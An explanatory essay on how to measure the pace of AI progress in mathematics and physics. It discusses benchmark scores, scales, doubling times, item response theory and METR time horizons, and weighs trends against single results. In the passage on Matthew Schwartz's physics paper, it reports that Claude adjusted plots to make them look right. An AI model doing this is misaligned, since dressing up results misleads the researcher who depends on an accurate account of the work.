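# How fast AI is improving at science, and how to weigh that pace against any single result

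## What a level, a rate and a single result each tell you

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work in mathematics, physics and computer science that only trained researchers could do a few years ago. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text, including proofs and computer code. People test the systems repeatedly on fixed sets of problems to see how good they are and how quickly they are improving. They also watch for individual achievements, such as a system settling a famous question like the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

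The level is how well the best available system does on a given measure at a given date. The rate of improvement is how much the level changes per month or year, on a stated scale, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. A single result is one achievement at one date, such as a proof, a discovery or a record score. Estimating a level takes at least one measurement, a rate at least two, and an acceleration at least three. Because every measurement has some error, claims about acceleration are usually the least reliable.

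### How new models arrive

A company builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning model came out in 2024. After training a model, the company releases it and works on the next one.

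The public level moves in steps as new models are measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running log kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in April. Each model is one dot on a chart, and a trend is a line drawn through the dots, so the trend depends on which models are included. METR warns readers not to treat its log as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the log had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all frontier models (among the most capable when released).

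### Benchmarks and verifiable tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is a good one to follow because models went from solving almost none of its hardest part, Tier 4, to solving nearly all of it in little more than a year. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. The Chinese technology site 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that each writer typically spent a few weeks on a research project, then condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

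According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may reason and run Python code for as long as its budget lasts, and must then submit a small Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The reasoning isn't scored, so a model can get the point with a numerical shortcut or a lucky assumption. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems between them, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but that the models had not properly justified.

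A question like this is a verifiable task, one whose answer a person or program can check quickly and reliably. Verifiable tasks are convenient for testing and also for training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and says it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the three measures on which it found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. A rate measured on verifiable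 tasks therefore probably overstates how fast AI is improving at everything else a scientist does.

### One test at four dates

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In October, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% the following March (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

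| Date | Best score (level) | Points gained per month since the previous date (rate) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | |
| October 2025 | 13% | 2.7 |
| November 2025 | 19% | 6 |
| March 2026 | 38% | 4.8 |

The 6 in the November row comes from only three more problems in a single month, and rates over such short periods vary a lot. The gain from October to March was 25 points in five months, or 5 points a month, compared with 2.7 a month before that, so progress accelerated on this scale.

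Measured as a ratio, the score grew 2.6-fold from July to October, or about 38% a month compounded, and 2.9-fold from October to March, or about 24% a month. On this scale, the same four numbers show a slowdown. Both calculations are correct, so a rate means little without a stated scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only rank models. If a score can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, no choice of scale will make it measure how fast AI is progressing. This objection is serious for percentage scores, because going from 5% to 10% may not be as hard as going from 50% to 55%.

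Scores are also noisy. One problem is worth about two points on a 48-problem test. GPT-5 Pro's record in October beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a lead that Epoch AI called not statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus six points, and three of its failures were connection errors that the scoring rule counted as wrong answers. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and, after regrading, adjusted the scores of several older models. The climb from 5% to 38% is much too big for this kind of noise to explain, but the difference between 2.7 and 5 points a month could be noise.

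In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had yet solved. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier systems had always looked for numerical shortcuts and that this solution was fairly close to his own. His comment on this single result describes the quality of the method, which a percentage score doesn't measure. It doesn't show how fast AI is improving, because it covers one model on one date.

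### Saturation

量子位 reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A score of 97.6% on the 41 unpublished problems means one wrong answer. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is, so the rate of improvement on this test has to fall to about zero.

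These later scores do not belong in the table because they come from a revised benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the original's problems. In Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. The increase from 38% on the old version to 83% on the new one is due partly to better models and partly to better questions.

AI models keep saturating benchmarks. Leading models solved under 2% of the original FrontierMath problems in November 2024, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest might remain unsolved by AI for several years. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but it took 14 months. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, treats this turnover of benchmarks as an indirect sign of acceleration. The link is loose because how long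 a benchmark lasts also depends on how hard its makers chose to make it. For example, Tier 4's replacement, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%, in the same season that it scored 97.6% on another mathematics test.

Progress on a benchmark can also slow long before scores approach 100%. CritPt is a set of 71 research-level physics challenges written by more than 50 physicists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 9.1% in late 2025, The Decoder reported, and by July 2026 the best score in The Aggregate Digest (2026) was 32.3%, a gain of nearly 3 points a month. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 35.7%, a gain of less than 1 point a month since July. Almost two thirds of the marks remained,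 so the 100% ceiling cannot explain the slowdown. The remaining problems may be much harder, or developers may have put less training into physics than into mathematics, but the scores alone cannot show the cause.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

Percentages stop at 100, but some other measures have no upper limit. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A measure like this can grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over each equal period.

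Suppose a level starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, reaching 32 hours after 35 months. On a chart with evenly spaced hours, the last doubling takes up half the height and the first few are hard to see, so steady doubling looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate, and acceleration shows up as an upward bend.

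The usual way to state such a rate is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If that is D months, a year holds 12/D doublings, and so

yearly growth = 2^(12/D)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it doubled about every seven months. That is 12/7, or about 1.71, doublings a year, so the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 (2^1.71) each year. Some writers quote the yearly factor directly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so growth of 10 times a year means about 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.6 months.

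Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives about 11-fold growth, while a 3.6-month one gives about 100-fold. Small errors in the doubling time matter too, since 4 months gives 8-fold growth a year and 3.6 months gives about 10-fold.

You also can't infer AI's level in a field from its doubling time, because AI can improve equally fast in two fields while being far better at one than the other. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields of work, but at quite different time horizons.

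### Two senses of significance

People may call a single result significant because it is valuable to science or because it is strong evidence of what AI can do, and a result can easily be one without the other. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Mathematicians were shocked, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and many who had dismissed the models began to use them. Yet the solutions added nothing to mathematics, because Olympiad problems have known answers. AlphaFold, by contrast, is enormously valuable to biology because it predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to work out by slow methods such as X-ray crystallography. But Jedlička classes it as a specialised system, and its success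 is very little evidence about whether a general language model can do research.

In either sense, the result has to be right. A formal, or computer-checked, proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a program can confirm that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the check passes, the reasoning holds, and people only need to check that the formal statement matches the claim they had in mind.

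How much a correct result reveals about ability depends on how often the system failed and how much of the work people did. Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He and three colleagues avoided that problem by reporting every outcome when they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and refines programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. None of the 23 is a landmark, but because the failures were also reported, they are better evidence of ability than a more impressive theorem published without that information.

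The share of human work is harder to measure. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method from 1983 always converges on an answer, which nobody had managed in 42 years. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back. He had a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof a few days later. He told Quanta Magazine that it was a good result but not the most important problem, and that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. The trend impressed him more: "If you look at the velocity of the improvement, that's staggering."

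## The argument that pace matters more than any one achievement

Several other scientists share Ryu's view that the pace is more striking than any one result. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A judgement of what AI can do today goes out of date within months, so a plan that has to last for years should rest on the rate of improvement. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, argues this way.
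2. Companies and researchers pick a single result out of many attempts, most of which they never report. A trend over many dates is harder to pick. Schwartz and Terence Tao both object to the picking.
3. A critic who judges results one at a time can raise the bar after each one, and so never has to change their mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes this charge.
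4. Therefore anyone who has to plan should give the rate more weight than any one achievement.

Nobody in this list has put forward the whole argument, and Tao and Aaronson have each said things that count against its conclusion.

### How quickly a snapshot dates

The mathematician Matt Baker put off writing a blog post about AI and mathematical research when he heard that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized in Lean. By the next week, in September 2026, there was also news about Navier–Stokes, so he wrote the post before going to bed in case something else happened the following week (Baker, 2026, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*).

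A physics test became outdated almost as fast. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes how Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, turned 50 unpublished results from colleagues into questions. Each would take a top expert in the field about a day to solve. The organisers had to make the questions harder with each new generation of models, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). In September 2026, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of them. By the time he released the full set in October, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of the 50, so any plan based on the September figure would have been out of date in about a month.

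Experts who base their forecasts on AI's current level can go wrong in the same way. The forecasts of Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, are unusually well documented. In a July 2025 comment that Simon Willison copied to his blog, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." In January 2026, Epoch AI interviewed him about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved one. Litt predicted that AI would solve none of the others autonomously within ten years, and he expected at most one solution of any kind. He said he had not yet seen "sparks" of what high-quality research needs.

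OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution that September. 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that a computer checked all of the roughly 17 million lines. People contributed to both results, so one of Litt's predictions may still hold because it specifies "autonomously". His prediction of at most one solution in ten years failed after ten months.

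One of the interviewers had meanwhile extrapolated the scores on FrontierMath and guessed that models would saturate it by the end of the following year, which was, if anything, too slow. Litt replied that saturating FrontierMath was "somehow not relevant" to the kind of discovery he had in mind. The extrapolation was more accurate than the expert's judgment of what models could do at the time, but it didn't predict when a model would solve a Millennium problem either. The episode is therefore a stronger reason to distrust judgments based on models' current abilities than to trust extrapolations.

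Litt changed his mind quickly. In March 2025 he offered 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Those odds give AI a 25% chance, which he thought was perhaps a little low in the January interview. In February he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). By August, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* was reporting that he had conceded.

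Schwartz reasons from pace more openly than anyone else here. In December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the shape of the debris from colliding electrons and positrons, the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student. He limited himself to written instructions. When he asked the leading models for the whole paper at once, they all failed. He then had Claude work through a plan of 102 small tasks, and in two weeks, after about 110 drafts, he had a publishable paper. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone. Along the way, Claude adjusted plots to make them look right and took a central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, a mistake that took Schwartz hours to find.

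People could cite this single result for or against AI, but Schwartz cares more about how fast the models improved. He thinks they could handle Harvard's graduate coursework by about August 2025 and a second-year project by December, and he says this result would have been impossible three months earlier. So he tells students not to write the models off because of the last mistake they saw. At a physics conference in March 2026, he showed a slide that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not," which Chua photographed (*Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, 2026).

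### Picking results and moving the bar

Schwartz finds the successes of fully automated "AI scientists" a little forced, because their developers "run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting". Tao makes the same complaint when he remarks on a sea of unreported failures. Looking at the trend gives some protection against this selective reporting. If a company always reports the best of 1,000 attempts, every point on its chart is too high, but the slope is still roughly right as long as the excess stays about the same.

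The protection disappears if the number of attempts grows. A company that reports the best of ten attempts one year and the best of 1,000 the next will appear to improve even if its model has not changed. This could easily happen with famous problems, because companies are willing to spend a lot on them. Aaronson puts OpenAI's computing bill for Navier–Stokes at $15 million or more. The second premise therefore holds for a fixed benchmark with a fixed budget, but much less well for a chart of announced discoveries.

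Aaronson accuses people of dishonestly changing what it would take to alarm them. Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI began solving Millennium problems. Now that it has, people say that of course it can do that, and ask to be told when it does something else. He calls this a "neverending shell game". He suggests imagining that the past few weeks' news had been sent back twenty years, and asking whether your earlier self would have seen in it the start of a runaway rise in AI's power. He thinks his would have.

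Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty is often to look at the finished proof, but that a finished proof tends to look easier than the problem did. He called this dangerous when evaluating a model, because it leads even honest people to raise their standards after the model has met them.

The charge is fair, but it is not a reason to favour trends over single results. The remedy is to set a bar in advance and stick to it, and a single result can clear that bar. Aaronson himself says that nobody now has to believe in "arguments and extrapolations", because the front-page news is enough. Critics can also move the bar with trends, by dropping each benchmark once models do well on it and pointing to a harder one.

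### What a single result can do that a trend cannot

A single success can refute the claim that AI will never do a certain thing, but a trend cannot, because a score can keep rising without the system ever doing that thing. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz at the March conference and gave his personal view, said that language models produce the consensus answer to hard questions and that AI is "incapable" of producing the non-consensus answers physics most needs. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine in April that he doubted AI could make "any dents" in the question of whether numbers like π + e can be written as fractions. One original and correct answer from AI would refute Ginsberg's view, and one proof would refute Pak's, but faster improvement on a benchmark would refute neither.

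Tao's doubts in the same article were similar. He compared current AI to jumping robots that can clear a six-foot wall no person could climb, but cannot plan a route up a mountain. The robots might come to jump ten feet or 100, he said, and still be nowhere near the Everests of mathematics. He had already allowed for fast progress, so more of it would not have changed his mind. The Navier–Stokes result, five months later, was much better evidence against his view, even allowing for the human work behind it.

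A single success can disprove the claim that AI will never do something, but it does not show how often a system can succeed. Litt's bet required a repeatable ability so that one odd counterexample to a conjecture would not settle the bet. Yet he told Epoch AI that if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, "probably we're past that".

Discoveries also differ enormously in value, but a simple count gives each the same weight. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks discoveries across many problems because their total reflects usefulness in the real world, and it found that reports of software vulnerabilities rose dramatically in 2026. Counting makes some sense for vulnerabilities, but less for mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers that it said settled over 300 important open problems. Settling the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years,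 would increase that total by one, or about a third of one percent. If it is worth 1,000 ordinary results, which is only a guess, it is worth about three times as much as the whole October release.

Ordinary results may still make great ones more likely. According to Litt, the grand theories of mathematics grow out of less celebrated people working through examples and noticing patterns. The unequal value of results is therefore a strong objection to measuring the gains of science by counting results, but a weaker objection to using the rate of results to predict what AI will be able to do.

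### Waiting for your own field

In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on the blog 4gravitons, the physicist turned science writer Matt von Hippel concedes that waiting for AI to reach your own field before counting its progress has a poor track record. After Deep Blue won at chess, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a computer, until AlphaGo beat them too. He still waits, with decent reason, because specialists know which results in their own subject are really out of reach but have to take someone's word for it in other fields.

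He used to study scattering amplitudes, the formulas for what happens when particles collide. In August 2026 he named results that would impress him, including a nine-loop calculation for six particles in N=4 super Yang–Mills, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Each loop makes the answer more precise but typically multiplies the work, which often grows exponentially or faster. Researchers already had methods that would work in principle, but he thought they lacked the computing power. If AI could do the calculation on an academic's budget, it would have found a way around a limit that everyone took for granted. Critics have often relied on such limits to dismiss the most frightening predictions about AI.

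Staff at Anthropic read the post, and within seven weeks Claude had done the nine-loop calculation for about $1,000. The model was not internal, so other scientists could soon try similar problems. Von Hippel discusses the outcome in *It Got to My Field* (2026). He says there that Anthropic paid him to write about it on its site, that he kept control of his opinions, and that he has not seen the model's logs.

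The result met von Hippel's bar but didn't show what he had meant it to show. The calculation turned out not to need enormous computing power, an established recipe was enough, and another group got most of the answer at about the same time with much less help from AI. He concluded that the result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do. Aaronson might suspect another shell game, and Litt's warning about judging difficulty in hindsight applies, but von Hippel gives a specific reason that other physicists can check.

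A single result is more useful to a working physicist than a rise in a general index, because it concerns a familiar task at a known price. Its weakness is that it comes without warning. Von Hippel learned of the answer less than seven weeks after he named the problem, and someone who ignores progress elsewhere may get no more notice than that.

### Solving problems as one part of science

The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, thinks the mathematical results have limited implications for other sciences. Mathematics, like chess, has formal rules, so it was "always going to be susceptible" to machines that apply rules step by step. Other sciences advance through experiments whose outcomes nobody can work out beforehand, and scientists have to live in the world to know what needs explaining. He also quotes an open letter by leading mathematicians,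 who call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

His "always" is easier to write in October 2026 than it would have been in January, when Litt, who knows the subject well, expected no such thing. The point about experiments does not depend on hindsight, and it limits how far a rate of progress measured in mathematics applies to laboratory work.

In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that problem-solving captures progress even within mathematics. On what she calls the checklist model, mathematics advances as people prove the items on a list of major problems that humans drew up fairly recently. On her generative encounter model, progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. If she is right, a benchmark trend and a proof of a Millennium problem both miss much of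 what matters, since both are about finishing items on a list. Her objection therefore gives no reason to favor single results over pace.

Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, say that models still struggle to build theories and find the right questions. In January, Litt had named specific signs that would impress him, including an interesting new definition, a new conjecture and a new technique. These seem hard to measure on any scale, so the first good evidence will probably be individual examples.

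### When the argument goes through

An argument from pace needs a scale that tracks what you are planning for, enough data points to estimate the rate of improvement, and a cause of improvement that will continue. Litt gave Epoch AI an example that meets all three conditions. For some problems in number theory, mathematicians know roughly how much computation an answer takes, so they use Moore's law, the steady growth in what computer chips can do, to predict the year in which someone will find it. Litt says such predictions are reasonably accurate. The scale is computation, which is what the problems require, the data cover decades, and the chip industry kept improving its chips.

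Schwartz's conference talk measured progress on the wrong scale. He said the intellectual capacity of language models was growing exponentially, based on their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which he said grew about tenfold a year. But parameters measure a model's size, and a company can make a model ten times larger without making it ten times better at physics. Even a steady trend in size would not support his prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence in five years.

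A flawed benchmark can also hide progress. GPT-6 Astra did no better on CritPt than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on its own would suggest that progress in physics had stalled. Sous (2026) reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that he and his colleagues had physicists at Yale audit leading physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and after expert re-grading the models were close to saturating the benchmarks. A month later Astra solved nearly all of Raju's problems. In AI research, benchmarks may instead overstate progress because they cover only narrow, verifiable tasks, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out.

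Schwartz's graduate-school comparison has too few data points. In his account, models went from first-year level in August 2025 to second-year level in December, which is one year of training in four months. His "blunt extrapolation" has them reaching the level of a finished PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. The arithmetic works, since 15 more months at that pace cover nearly four more years of study. But if models had actually reached first-year level in June, the same calculation would give autumn 2027, and if they had reached it in October, it would give summer 2026. The years of study may not be equal steps either, because he says the later ones require choosing a direction, and he thinks models lack the taste for that.

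A measured rate of progress can go out of date, just as a single result can, because the cause of the progress can change. In 2026 David Parkes, Harvard's dean of engineering, said that AI capabilities were doubling every seven months, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. That figure matches the 2025 estimate for the time horizon, but the time horizon had since begun to grow about tenfold a year, perhaps because of reasoning models.

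Progress can also stop when its cause runs out. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves, and as Litt understands the history, mathematicians expected a proof of the original hypothesis to follow soon. But some of Weil's steps make no sense for ordinary whole numbers, and nobody has found a way to replace them.

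## Choosing a scale: test scores, combined indices and task length

People measure AI's scientific ability on four main scales: the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, an index built from many tests, the length of task a model can finish, and how well a model predicts text. The rate of improvement can differ greatly between these scales, even for the same models over the same months.

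### Percentage scores

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for people outside their field, even with a search engine. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% correctly. OpenAI reported about 78% for its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

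One percentage point on this test is easy to understand as two questions, but it is much less clear how much two more correct answers matter. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a small gain in score can go with a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. For an ability like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising it further would be "mere icing on the cake".

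Gains in percentage points also have to shrink near the ceiling. One way to allow for this is to convert the score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6, and the scale has no upper limit. If p is the current score as a fraction, a small step in log-odds raises the score by p(1 − p) times that step. The multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%. A log-odds step that adds 5 points at 50% therefore adds about 1.8 points at 90% and 0.4 at 98%.

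The table applies both scales to GPQA Diamond and to the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Test and period | Best score | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Nov 2023 to Sep 2024 | 39% to 78% | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, Sep 2024 to Nov 2025 | 78% to 92% | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Jul to Oct 2025 | 5% to 13% | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Oct 2025 to Mar 2026 | 13% to 38% | 5.0 | 0.28 |

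Progress on GPQA slowed by three quarters in points but by only half in log-odds, so the ceiling on scores explains part of the slowdown in points. On FrontierMath, the log-odds show a slight slowdown, as the ratios between scores did, because scores were rising from the bottom of the scale, where each equal improvement adds more points than the last.

Log-odds also have a weakness near the top of the scale, where they depend on very few questions. GPT-6 Astra got one of 41 questions wrong on the revised Tier 4, which gives odds of 40 to 1. One more mistake would have roughly halved the odds, to 39 to 2, and a perfect score would have made them infinite.

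Guessing distorts low scores on multiple-choice tests in a similar way. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average, and GPT-4's 39% was much less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI corrects scores on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, with the formula (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate), where the maximum can be below 100% if some questions are faulty. With a maximum of 100%, the formula turns a GPQA score of 39% into 19% and a score of 92% into 89%.

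The UK AI Security Institute compares models' scores on chemistry and biology questions with those of PhD-level experts, and by the end of 2025 it had found models ahead of the experts. The comparison makes the scores easier to interpret, but it obscures the fact that they can't exceed 100%. If the experts get half the questions right, no model can get more than twice their score, so a plot of that ratio will level off at two even if models keep improving.

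One big advantage of percentage scores for a scientist is that a chemistry score is about chemistry. But the test questions have known answers and require no laboratory work, so the scores cover only a small part of what a chemist does.

### Combined indices

A test that separated models well in 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and a test hard enough for the new models would have given the old ones close to zero. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, puts such tests on one scale. Its basic formula is

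P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When θ equals b, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

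A program estimates abilities and difficulties, since nobody observes them directly. It starts with guesses for every θ, a and b, then adjusts them until the predicted probabilities match the recorded right and wrong answers as closely as possible. Suppose it finds that an easy test has difficulty 0, a hard test has difficulty 4, and a is 1 for both. Three models would then score as follows.

| Model | Ability θ | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4) |
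|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| New | 5 | 99% | 73% |

If the old model had taken only the easy test and the new model only the hard one, both would have scored 73%. They could still be compared through the middle model, which took both tests. It scored 95% on the easy test, which is 3 in log-odds, and 27% on the hard one, which is −1, so the hard test is four units harder. Since the old and new models got the same score on their respective tests, the new model must be four units more able. This estimate depends on the middle model's scores. If it had scored 97% on the easy test, the estimated gap would have been about 4.5 units.

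Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale in this way, treating each benchmark, rather than each question, as an item with its own difficulty. Epoch AI also built a mathematics index from individual questions in FrontierMath, two easier tests and the MathArena collection. It set a = 1 and b = 0 for a question of median difficulty, then rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, making it comparable with the ECI.

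A point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more able. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov uses as a reference in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At that pace, a point is about three weeks of progress.

An index partly addresses the complaint that benchmark scores only rank models, because its formula also gives distances between them. But those distances depend on assuming that success follows a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the middle of the data equally well but give different distances at the extremes, where the newest models usually are.

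For science, the bigger problem is that each model gets only one θ. A model that is strong in programming and weak in chemistry can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths, and a large gain in chemistry alone may hardly move the index. A mathematician would learn more from the mathematics index than from the ECI, and a chemist would need an index built from chemistry tests.

Scores also depend on how a company runs the tests. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, includes unreleased models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and Astra in its public one. That difference in setup could plausibly account for the three-point gap, which equals about two months of progress. The strongest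 internal Claude model scored 186.3 in November 2026, so a chart of only public models was already out of date.

### Time horizon

The time horizon also comes from item response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But METR ties a task's difficulty to something familiar, the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR estimates the horizon in five steps.

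1. Researchers collect tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The January 2026 version has 228, nearly all relevant to software engineering.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure.
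3. Each AI model attempts every task several times without help. How long the model takes doesn't count.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve relating success to human time t.
5. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is

logit P = a − b·log2(t)

where logit P is the log-odds of success. The letters have new meanings here: a is the model's log-odds on a task of one time unit, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

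If time is measured in minutes, a model with a = 6 and b = 1 has a horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes. It succeeds on about 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour ones, and it reaches 80% success only when tasks are as short as 25 minutes. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can reliably do an hour of someone's work.

METR based its original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, published in March 2025, on 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The table compares the two sets of tasks, using models released up to late 2025.

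| | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time, 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 onwards match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For the later periods, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, steepening the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

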